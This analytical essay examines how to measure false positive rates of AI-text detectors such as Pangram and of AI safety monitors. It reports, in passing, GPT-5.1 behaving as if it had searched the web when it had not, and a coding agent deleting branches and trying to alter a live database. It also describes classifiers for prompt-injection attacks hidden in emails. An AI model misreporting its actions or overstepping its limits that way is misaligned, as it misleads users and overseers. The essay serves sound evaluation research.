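The most direct way to rule out memorisation is to test a detector on old texts that cannot have been in its training data. *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes such a test. The blogger first ran Pangram on many stories from RoyalRoad, a website for serial fiction, and it flagged none from before ChatGPT. But Pangram could have collected those stories online, so the blogger bought old books that had no e-book on Amazon and no copy on the Internet Archive, cut off the spines, and scanned the pages. The 45 books came to 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments.

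Pangram labelled one segment AI and three AI-assisted. The blogger traced all four to Mistral's AI character-recognition service, which had generated tables where the scanned pages were blank. One of the tables, in a book called *Double Duty Nurse*, was in Chinese. Comparing the text with the page image is a sound way to dismiss a flag, because anyone can do it without judging whether the prose sounds artificial.

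That leaves no false positives among 8,029 segments. A detector that accepted only the texts it had memorised would have flagged nearly all of them, so the test refutes that version of the worry. If the segments are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.037% on the FPR, or about one error in 2,700 segments. This result is consistent with the rate of one in 10,000 that the blogger quotes for Pangram, but does not confirm it. At that rate, a test of this size would produce no errors 45% of the time.

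The test also limits how much Pangram's memory of its training text could be lowering its measured FPR elsewhere. If its FPR were 0.01% on text it had trained on and 0.1% on everything else, the scanned books should have produced about eight false flags, and the chance of none would be about one in 3,000. If the FPR on unseen text were 0.03%, only three times the rate on training text, the chance of no flags would be 9%. The test therefore makes a large effect very unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

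These figures are somewhat optimistic because each book supplied about 178 segments, and errors within a book may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would raise the upper bound from 0.037% to 0.10%. If we count whole books instead of segments, the test shows only that at most 6.4% of such books would contain a false flag.

The scanned books themselves were new to Pangram, but its training data includes other books, possibly some by the same authors. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model from Anthropic, about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public, and it named the reviewer correctly for 55% of them. Its success depended heavily on having seen the reviewer's other writing. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it labelled as very familiar, but of fewer than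 2% of texts by people it labelled as unfamiliar. There is no evidence that Pangram recognises authors in this way. To rule it out, a tester would need books that have no digital copy and whose authors have no other work online.

All the scanned books were also old, so the imaginary detector that accepts anything that looks older than 2022 would have scored perfectly on this test.

### Holding out a whole source

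A vendor can test whether its detector depends on familiar sources by leaving one source out of training. In 2024, Emi and Spero removed all email from their detector's training set and ran the detector on the Enron emails, which became public after the energy company's collapse. The FPR was 0.8%, forty times the average of 0.02% on held-out documents across domains. They then retrained the detector on all but 1,000 of the Enron emails, and it flagged none of those 1,000. At the earlier rate, it would have flagged about eight, and the chance of flagging none would have been about 0.03%.

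So training on a source can greatly reduce the errors on other items from the same source, even if the detector has memorised none of them. Part of the improvement may be specific to Enron, because the retrained detector had seen other messages from the same company, and email replies often quote earlier messages. Emi and Spero would have needed messages from a different organisation to find out how much it had learned about email in general. They also report an FPR of 0.00% for email in a table of results after hard-negative mining, and say that neither model in the table had seen email. They do not explain how this fits with the 0.8%. The table's figure could come from the retrained model.

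Pangram has replaced this version several times, so the 0.8% is weak evidence of how it performs on email today. The size of the gap between a familiar source and an unfamiliar one still matters. A university that wants to know the FPR on its students' lab reports should care whether the vendor trained on lab reports, and it can't tell that from a very low rate on news articles.

Monitors of unsafe inputs can depend even more on the source of the data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to flag malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Several datasets were entirely malicious and others, such as the Enron emails, were entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset.

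Fomin measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the classifiers ranked the benign prompt above the malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contained the information needed for the shortcut.

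The AUC is not an FPR. This shortcut also helps a text detector much less if it was trained on mirrored pairs, because when every human review has an AI counterpart, recognising a text as a review does not reveal whether a human or an AI wrote it. Pangram's rate is probably higher on unfamiliar email just because the detector had too few examples to learn what human email looks like. In both cases, testing on familiar sources gives a misleadingly low FPR.

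### Texts from after the training cutoff

Desai and colleagues used newer material to test for contamination. Most of their detectors are general language models prompted to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which may well include the public benchmarks. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, also included Pangram 4.1 in the comparison.

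On 9,687 English human documents from public benchmarks, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Zero flags in a sample this size gives an upper bound of 0.031% on the false positive rate, but the test is not entirely fresh because the benchmarks include passages from Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues. The result also depends on how Desai and colleagues cleaned the data. They excluded 2,002 of the original 11,689 human documents, including all non-English ones and some web pages with machine-translated text or AI-written summaries. Pangram's accuracy on the original set was 99.9%, or between 6 and 17 errors allowing for rounding, so nearly all of its errors must have been on excluded documents. There were good reasons to exclude such material, but if the detectors' own flags helped to identify the bad pages, the cleaning is part of the reason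 Pangram flagged none of the remaining documents.

Desai and colleagues collected 200 stories that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol could not have memorised, because people had published them or AI had generated them after both models' training cutoffs. Both models judged who wrote the prose almost as accurately as they did on older fiction. Opus 5.5 got 98.7% right, compared with 99.2% on the older fiction, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.5%, compared with 98.1%. Memorised benchmarks are therefore unlikely to explain most of their success.

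The stories are much weaker evidence about the FPR. Only 100 of them had human prose, so even if a detector flagged none of those, its FPR could still be 3%. Fifty of the 100 were people's rewrites of AI-generated plots. The other 50 came from literary venues in October 2026, so their human authorship is less certain than that of old stories. Desai and colleagues did not run Pangram on this set.

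They did run Pangram on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, but they treated its verdicts as the correct answers. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human. Gemini 4 Carbon's labels matched Pangram's about 95.5% of the time. Of the roughly 45 disagreements, about four were articles that only Carbon labelled AI, and about 41 were articles that only Pangram did. Pangram's FPR on this news would be nearly 5% if Carbon were right about all of them, and could be zero if Pangram were. The data don't show which is closer to the truth.

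Carbon flagged 0.5% of the supposedly human text in the new articles, about fifty times its rate on human text in the old benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer AI models may have written some of the articles and that Pangram failed to detect this. Carbon may also make more mistakes on recent human prose, or its earlier rate may have been low because it was trained on the public benchmarks. Since only about four articles were flagged, someone could ask the journalists how they wrote them, but their answers would be weaker evidence than a publication date from before AI could have written the articles.

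Desai and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on the period a text comes from. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models. Relying on dates can mislead the model. When it cited a date in this way for texts in which AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% for such texts overall. The dates may not have caused all of those errors, since the model may cite a date mainly when it finds little other evidence.

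To isolate the effect of dates, Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents and ran the models again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on the prose, about as many as when they judged the same text twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, was more sensitive to the new dates. It changed 18 prose verdicts to AI, compared with 9 when it judged the same text twice. When judging whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, it changed 29 verdicts to AI, compared with 8 on a repeat.

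This shows that the three stronger models seldom depend on the year printed in a text, but they could still be affected by other signs of its age. If someone changes the year in an article about the 2016 election to 2026, the article still names the original candidates and uses vocabulary from 2016. Desai and colleagues did not test this change on Pangram, which was trained quite differently.

### Rebuilding a test set from fresh items

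Image recognition researchers have faced a similar problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of work on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, had produced models that were good only at those test images. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, using images from the same sources and similar labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled.

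A drop like this does not prove that the models had adapted to the old test set. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Applied to a detector's FPR, with *S* for the original test set, *S′* for the replica, and *D* and *D′* for the wider populations of text behind them, the split is

*f*(*S*) − *f*(*S′*) = [*f*(*S*) − *f*(*D*)] + [*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D′*)] + [*f*(*D′*) − *f*(*S′*)]

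The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the original test items, by training on them or by choosing models that do well on them. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is chance variation, which depends on the size of the replica.

Recht and colleagues compared many models to separate the first two explanations. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since their developers had the most time to tune them to the old images. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost less. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly, so small decisions about which items to include had a large effect.

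The same comparison would help explain Pangram's improvement on poetry. A tester could collect 2,000 old human poems that were never online and run versions 3.1 and 3.3 on them, if Pangram still offers the older one. If the poems are about as difficult as those in Pangram's test set, version 3.1 should flag about 70. Version 3.3 should flag about 10 if the improvement is general, and closer to 70 if it applies only to the original poems. If the new poems are harder or easier, both counts will shift, but comparing the versions will still be informative.

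A detector with a very low error rate would need a much larger replica. Distinguishing an FPR of 0.01% from one of 0.03% takes tens of thousands of texts, and few people will scan that many books. A replica also has to contain items the vendor could not have collected. New pages from the same public archive are not enough if the vendor has already searched the whole archive for errors.

### Why outsiders can't detect the overlap

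Membership inference methods try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The simplest one uses the fact that a language model tends to assign higher probabilities to texts it trained on. But these probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) lists several standard methods that can't be computed on closed systems. The paper's alternative examines text that the model generates, but a detector like Pangram returns only labels and scores. The scores don't help much, because a good detector gives nearly all human texts a low score, whether it trained on them or not.

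Membership inference methods may also seem to work partly because they pick up on a text's age, a weakness that is especially relevant to old data. Researchers often test these methods by comparing texts from before a model's training cutoff, which it probably trained on, with texts from afterwards, which it cannot have seen. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the methods look far more successful in this setting than when both groups come from the same period. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that one can often separate the two groups without using the model, by guessing whether a text is from before or after 2023.

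A control experiment in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia articles from after 2023 with older ones that the developers had kept out of training. The model had trained on neither group, but the membership tests still separated the two groups because the tests were detecting the articles' age.

If a detector gives old published texts lower scores than new private ones, it may have memorised the old texts, or the scores may reflect their age. To separate these causes, both groups need to be old. For example, one could compare newly scanned books with already digitised books from the same years. The groups may still differ in other ways, because the books people chose to digitise first are probably not the same kind as the ones they left out.

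If a detector's training sources are known, testers can leave out benchmarks that overlap with them, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* does. For a closed detector, the vendor could search its training data for a tester's items and close copies, then report the FPR with and without the matches, without publishing any licensed text. Testers still would not learn from this search how the detector treats human writing from after 2021, because Pangram's known human text ends that year.

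## How benign material changes after the baseline was collected

The third premise is that the old texts resemble what people submit today. If they don't, they give the wrong FPR, even if they are human-written and new to the detector. The premise can fail because the mix of texts changes, such as when a journal starts to receive more translated papers. It can also fail because people start to write the same kind of text differently, which makes the detector err more or less often. Old data is enough to correct for a new mix, but it can't show how often the detector errs on a new style.

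### The FPR as a weighted sum

Suppose we divide benign texts into groups, such as poems and stories. If *w*₁ is the first group's share of all benign texts and *f*₁ is the fraction of that group the detector flags, and so on for the other groups, the overall FPR is

*w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 has an FPR of 0.49% on poetry and 0.01% on long creative writing. Suppose a literary magazine uses this version, and poems have grown from 5% of its human submissions in 2019 to 40% today.

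| | Share of poems | FPR on poems | FPR on stories | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5% | 0.49% | 0.01% | 0.034% |
| Today, if only the mix changed | 40% | 0.49% | 0.01% | 0.202% |
| Today, if poets' style changed too | 40% | 0.98% | 0.01% | 0.398% |

The new mix alone raises the FPR sixfold. The magazine could calculate this from its 2019 archive by measuring the FPR for each kind of text and weighting each rate by that kind's current share. This is called reweighting, and epidemiologists do the same when they compare death rates between countries with different age structures. But if the detector now flags human poems twice as often because poets write differently, reweighting still gives 0.202%, half the true rate.

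The magazine can count the poems among all its submissions, but reweighting requires their share of the human submissions. If 40% of all submissions are poems, and AI wrote half of the stories but none of the poems, then poems are 57% of the human submissions and the FPR is 0.28%. The rate for each group can also be imprecise. The 0.01% for creative writing comes from a single flag among 10,495 texts, and the exact interval extends up to 0.05%.

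Some groups of benign material have no examples in the old data. For instance, a course may now assign essays about how students used ChatGPT. No such essays exist from 2019, so there is no false positive rate to reweight for that group.

### How far groups and detectors differ

Reweighting would hardly matter if a detector had about the same FPR on every kind of text. Pangram 3.3 comes fairly close to this outside poetry. Its rate is 0.01% on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews and Amazon's technical documentation, 0.02% on recipes, 0.03% on news and 0.04% on how-to articles. The rounded rates imply that Pangram flagged about 187 of the 473,826 human texts in the table, or 0.04%. Poems made up under 3% of those texts but a third of the errors. Weighting the twelve datasets equally gives 0.07% instead. Neither figure is right for a particular school or magazine, because both depend on which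 datasets the vendor chose.

Masrour and colleagues also warn that bullet-point lists, reference sections and "templated or automated writing" are more prone to false positives, but their table has no separate rate for any of these. A company that wants to check form letters would have to measure the rate by running the detector on its own old ones.

Non-native English writers are the best-known problem group. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so plain vocabulary evidently made those detectors more likely to flag an essay. Pangram 3.3 flags none of the 91, but a sample that small only shows that its FPR on such essays is below about 3%. The essays have also been public for years,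 so the vendor could have trained on them. Isley and colleagues provide better evidence that the problem has shrunk. They found no sign that GPTZero's FPR was higher for international applicants than for domestic ones.

*Style as a Confound* ran 13 openly available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native speakers sent to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2022. The detectors' FPRs ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for Log-rank.

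I wouldn't put much weight on the most extreme rates. Several of these detectors produce a raw statistic, such as how predictable the words are on average. The study converted each statistic to a score between 0 and 1 and set every threshold at 0.5. Log-rank gave the human documents an average score of 0.98, so it flagged all of them. Anyone using it in practice would choose a higher threshold. Some rates also differ between the study's tables. For example, the detector MAGE has an FPR of 16.7% in one and 21.9% in another.

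Detectors may differ in which groups of text they falsely flag most often. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) tested open detectors on three sets of human text. One variant of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of short stories but only 4% of texts assembled from people's social media posts. One variant of DeTeCtive flagged 42% of the stories and 68% of the social media texts. So a tester who wants to reweight the groups has to measure each group's false positive rate on the detector being tested.

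### A rate that moved before ChatGPT

The FPR can change a lot within the old data. Isley and colleagues also ran Pangram on the admissions essays, and these are the results for the three cycles before ChatGPT, counting a "mixed" verdict as a flag:

| Cycle | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 2.8% | 11.9% |

The rise between 2021 and 2022 is too large to be chance. Among applicants, it is 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3. Nearly all of it comes from mixed verdicts, since Pangram classed at most 0.1% of essays as fully AI-written in any of these years. GPTZero's rates rose much less.

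The cause is unknown. The programme was the same and the essay prompts were largely the same, but the applicants may have been different. The programme did not require a standardised test score in 2020 or 2021, and the reported standard errors imply that roughly half as many people applied in 2022 as in 2020. Some applicants may also have used early AI writing tools, in which case some of Pangram's flags were correct. Either way, a tester who pooled the three years would get an FPR of about 1.8%, well below the rate for the most recent year. A tester can easily split old data by year and check for a trend before assuming that the rate has stayed the same since.

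Even the lowest of these rates is 70 times the 0.02% that Masrour and colleagues report for academic writing in English. An admissions office that relied on the vendor's figure would have badly underestimated how many honest applicants get a mixed verdict.

### Polishing by human editors

*Style as a Confound* comes close to an experiment that changes only style. For each document, the study had the author's original and a version corrected by a native-speaker editor. Company policy barred the editors from using AI to rewrite text. The topic and author stayed the same, so any difference in the flags comes from the editing.

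Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's FPR from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. So if human writing in general became more polished, some detectors would wrongly flag more of it and others less.

MAGE's FPR may already have fallen on newer documents. In the table that allows the comparison, MAGE flagged 21.9% of the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022 and only 10.1% of those from 2023 to 2025. Nobody checked whether the recent documents were written without AI, but AI text should normally raise the flag rate. For MAGE's FPR to have stayed at 21.9%, more than half of the recent documents would have to be AI-written, and MAGE would have to have missed all of them. That is possible, because many authors may run a draft through ChatGPT before paying an editor. A lower FPR seems the simpler explanation, although the mix of documents that customers send may also have changed. RoBERTa's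 flag rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%.

### Whether people now write more like AI

If people pick up habits from the AI text they read, a detector trained on older writing will score their own prose as more like AI. This is hard to test on recent writing, because AI may have written it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared over 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also had a language model improve 3,000 human passages. The papers changed in broadly the same ways as the passages, which suggests much of the change comes from authors using AI directly. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI overuses have become more common in news, while matched ordinary words have not. Journalists use AI too, so direct use could also explain this increase.

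Researchers have therefore turned to unscripted speech, where people can't easily use AI to choose their words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed over a million hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The recordings included conversational podcasts and academic talks on YouTube, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found an increase in unscripted speech, but it was moderate and much weaker than the spikes in writing. The paper can't definitively attribute the increase to AI, because some of these words may have been spreading already, and "align" may be more common because people now talk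 about aligning AI with human values.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, in eight languages, people talking with a language model adjust their wording to it about as much as they do to another person. Whether they keep the habit after the conversation ends is a separate question.

People may also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the vocabulary of scientific papers changed only in select words, some of which became more common after 2022 and then less common. The pattern is strongest in computer science, where authors probably know best which words AI overuses. Newer models may also use those words less.

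Recent abstracts may be closer to Pangram's threshold even when Pangram doesn't flag them. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80.1% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. It had already flagged 14.9% of the recent originals. Even if it flagged the rewrites of all of those, it flagged 77% of the other recent rewrites, still well above 64.4%. Human authors may now write more like AI, or many of them may have used AI, but too little for Pangram to flag. The two groups of abstracts may also differ in other ways.

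There is decent evidence that people have adopted some of AI's vocabulary in speech, but much less evidence that their unaided writing has changed enough to affect a detector. None of these studies measures how such changes affect a detector's false positive rate.

### A word that people and models adopt together

An FPR could rise without anybody imitating AI. Suppose a new word, perhaps the name of a new technology, enters the language in 2027 and soon appears in 2% of human texts and 2% of AI texts. Its presence isn't evidence of who wrote a text. But if a vendor, like Pangram, trains its detector on human text from before 2022 and on recent AI text, the detector will learn to treat the word as evidence of AI.

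Suppose the detector flags a text when it puts the odds of AI authorship at 100 to 1 or more, and the new word multiplies the odds by 20. The detector now flags a human text containing the word if its odds would otherwise be at least 5 to 1. Suppose also that, without the word, 0.01% of human texts reach 100 to 1 and another 1% fall between 5 to 1 and 100 to 1. If 2% of the texts in that second group contain the word, the detector flags another 0.02% of human texts, and the FPR triples from 0.01% to 0.03%.

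A test on old data would miss this because no old text contains the word. The measured rate would stay at 0.01% however many old texts the tester used. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because there are no old texts with the word to give more weight to.

A real detector uses many features, and a good one may give any single word very little weight. But language changes in many small ways over five years, and each change that appears only in the AI half of the training data makes the detector more likely to label recent human text as AI-written. The vendor could fix this by training on recent human text, but it would need a reliable way to identify that text.

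### Recent text that is known to be human

The direct test is to run a detector on recent text that people wrote under observation. No commercial detector appears to have a published false positive rate on such text.

The closest evidence comes from one university course, described in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*. The instructor ran Pangram on a sample of students' reading responses from seven years. It flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT, but the flag rate had risen to 42% by autumn 2025. In spring 2026, the instructor required students to link to each piece's version history, told them that Pangram would check every response, and gave zeros for AI writing. Pangram flagged 3 of 50 responses from that term.

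The FPR in that sample was at least 6% if all three flags were wrong, but it could be zero if students still used AI for those three responses. The instructor caught students using AI that year, so some of the flags may well be right. A version history is good evidence of how a text was written, but a student can retype a chatbot's answer, and the instructor says that students may have become better at hiding AI use. Even with a perfect record of authorship, 50 responses would be too few to measure a low FPR.

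Experiments on AI-assisted writing also produce texts written without AI, which can be used to measure a detector's false positive rate. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people write short personal pieces, such as wedding vows and apology letters. For the study's comparison, each person wrote two pieces without AI. These 162 texts are public, so anyone could run a detector on them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 45 people write an essay without a language model on whether money leads to happiness.

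Neither set would provide strong evidence. Even if a detector flagged none of the 162 texts, that would only support an FPR below 1.8%. Baumler and colleagues also accepted pieces as short as 150 characters, which is too short for a detector to judge well. The participants worked online for pay, and some of those told not to use AI may have used it in another window.

### When honest writers use AI to edit

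So far a benign text has meant one that a person wrote without AI, but many current policies are looser. The NeurIPS chairs, for instance, allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing. Under such a rule, a paper that its author wrote and an AI copy-edited is benign, and a flag on it is a false positive. Texts from before 2022 include almost no such papers.

Detectors often flag AI-edited text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) asked language models to make extremely minor improvements to human texts. GLTR, an older detector, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts and 40.87% of those polished by GPT-4o. The early 2025 version of Pangram flagged 42.56% of the texts polished by Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, and GPTZero flagged 64.71% of them.

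Permitted AI copy-editing can easily add far more to the false positive rate (FPR) than errors on unaided text do. If 30% of honest authors use AI this way and the detector flags 40% of their papers, the FPR is at least 12%, even if the detector never flags an author who didn't use AI.

Flags on edited text are sometimes more reasonable than they look, because language models often change more than users ask. Abdulhai and colleagues gave models 86 student essays from 2021 and found that even edits restricted to grammar significantly altered the meaning. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude Haiku model, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An author who asked for a grammar check and accepted that edit has not knowingly broken a rule, but the AI chose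 some of the words and changed the argument. The rewrites in Karr and colleagues' study went further because the prompt asked for better prose and required some changes. The rate of flags on those rewrites is therefore a poor estimate of the FPR under a policy that allows only grammar correction.

A user first has to decide which edits are acceptable. Pangram 3.3 can help somewhat, because it scores text from 0 to 1 and labels scores from 0.25 to 0.5 "lightly AI-assisted" and from 0.5 to 0.75 "moderately AI-assisted". A school that allows grammar help could act only on scores of 0.75 or more, but it would still need to know how often permitted edits raise a human essay's score to that level.

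A tester can still use old data by taking essays from 2019, having a current AI tool make exactly the edits the policy allows, and running the detector on the results. This gives a false positive rate for honest writers who make these edits, a group missing from the old data. The tester can then weight this rate by the group's share of all honest writers, which has to come from another source, such as an anonymous survey.

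### Spectrum bias and two-gate designs

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called spectrum bias, for decades. It occurs when the people in a study of a test don't cover the range of people who will later take it. A test's FPR depends on which people without the disease take it. Suppose researchers try out a blood test for bowel cancer on patients with advanced cancer and on healthy young volunteers. The test may separate the two groups almost perfectly. Doctors will then use it on people with pain or bleeding, and the FPR will be higher because many of them have another bowel disease that raises the same substance in the blood.

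Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-Control and Two-Gate Designs in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, call the flawed study "two-gate" because sick and healthy people enter it separately, under different criteria. In a single-gate study, people suspected of having the disease all enter the same way, and the researchers find out afterwards who has it.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 184 studies of 218 tests to measure how study design affects reported accuracy. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the odds in someone without it. Studies that took patients and controls from separate groups reported ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. A later analysis by Rutjes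 and colleagues (2006) put the factor at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but its interval, from 0.6 to 37, is too wide for the estimate to add much.

Suppose a test has a measured sensitivity of 90% and a measured FPR of 1%. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 99 = 891. If the true ratio is a third of that, 297, and the sensitivity is right, the true FPR is 2.9%. If the study exaggerated sensitivity and specificity equally on the odds scale, the true FPR is 1.7%.

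Tests that pair old human text with new AI text are two-gate studies. Epoch AI, for example, took its human passages from well-known writers with a large body of work from before 2022 and its AI passages from three models released much later. The models imitated the writers' styles, which made the AI text harder to detect but did not make the human text more like what a school receives. The human passages include no student essays, form letters or text copy-edited by AI.

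Nobody has measured how much this design overstates the accuracy of AI detectors, and there is no reason to expect the factor of three from medicine to apply. The bias is probably in the same direction, because the old sets lack several kinds of text that are hard for detectors to classify.

The way people use a detector can also make the benign texts harder to classify. Suppose a detector would flag 10 of a university's 10,000 human essays, an FPR of 0.1%. If instructors only check essays that already sound like AI to them, they might check 500 of the human ones. The features that make instructors suspicious probably also cause false flags, so these 500 could easily include 5 of the 10. The FPR among the human essays they check would then be 1%, ten times the rate for all human essays. Checking fewer essays cuts the number of false flags from 10 to 5, but an instructor shouldn't treat a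 flag as independent confirmation of the suspicion.

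## Benign baselines for monitors of unsafe outputs and agent actions

The date of a text can be enough to show that no language model wrote it, but old requests and agent actions may still be harmful. People have asked chatbots for dangerous instructions for as long as chatbots have existed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists past incidents in which a coding agent deleted code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a live database. To measure a safety monitor's FPR on old logs, someone has to judge which items are benign, or have good grounds for assuming that nearly all are.

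Whether an action is benign depends on the monitor's policy and on the circumstances. A coding agent's upload is routine if it goes to the team's private repository, but it may be a leak if the repository is public. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's monitor of agent actions now checks which kind of repository the code is going to. A tester can't apply that rule to an old log that records only the command.

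Reviewers can also miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once people use a model for real tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a failure the company named "calculator hacking". A reviewer who didn't know about this behaviour might well have labelled those responses benign. A tester would then count a monitor's correct flags on them as false positives.

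Sometimes a log's source is enough to label it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real users or from tests of the model. Because they already knew each conversation's source, they could tell without reviewers that GPT-5.2 wrongly classed 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as tests. For most kinds of unsafe behaviour no such record exists, so testers use older user traffic, harmless requests that look harmful, or transcripts of earlier models. The choice can change the measured FPR by a large factor.

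### Older user traffic

Laboratories use WildChat more openly than any other archive. It is a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Anthropic uses WildChat to set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

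*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. At that rate nearly all the refusals must be errors, even without labeling the traffic. A later version covered only chemical weapons, and its thresholds kept the added false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations to 0.5% or less. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The paper counts the whole increase as over-refusal, although a few of the 19 users may have asked about chemical weapons. The increase leaves out any harmless conversation that the classifiers flagged but the chatbot would have refused anyway.

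Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then recorded how often they refused live queries in the first week of use. A pair of classifiers in the style of the 2025 system refused 0.073%, and a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question refused 0.038%. Both systems refused a smaller share of live queries than of the older WildChat data, and their live rates differed by a factor of nearly two even though their WildChat rates were the same.

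The two systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask for different things, and this could explain part of the gap. One possible reason both rates fell is that WildChat contains more requests that deserve a refusal, since free access could attract people who want to test a chatbot's limits. Another is that Claude's users perhaps ask fewer harmless questions that confuse the classifiers. Only the second would mean that the FPR is lower on current traffic, and without labels we can't tell from the refusal rates which explanation is right.

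The final system in the same paper scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody labelled these queries either, so this flag rate is only a rough upper bound on the FPR.

Cunningham and colleagues report a large improvement by comparing an increase in refusals per conversation (0.38%) with the share of queries refused (0.05%). The difference in units matters because if each query had an independent 0.1% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations with four queries would contain a refusal. The pair of classifiers in the older style also refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the apparent drop must come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or the different unit.

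A tester can try to turn old traffic into known negatives by removing the harmful items, usually with a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, for instance, used one to pick harmless chemistry questions out of WildChat. Such a filter will probably also remove some harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the ones a monitor is most likely to flag wrongly. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 benign requests, an FPR of 0.5%. If the filter wrongly discards 40 of those 50, the measured FPR is 10 in 9,960, or 0.1%.

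Leaving difficult items unlabelled can have the same effect. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) on conversations about hacking. A language model labels the passages, and the evaluation excludes any it leaves unlabelled. If most of those are ambiguous, the probes will have a higher FPR in use than in the test.

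### Harmless requests that look harmful

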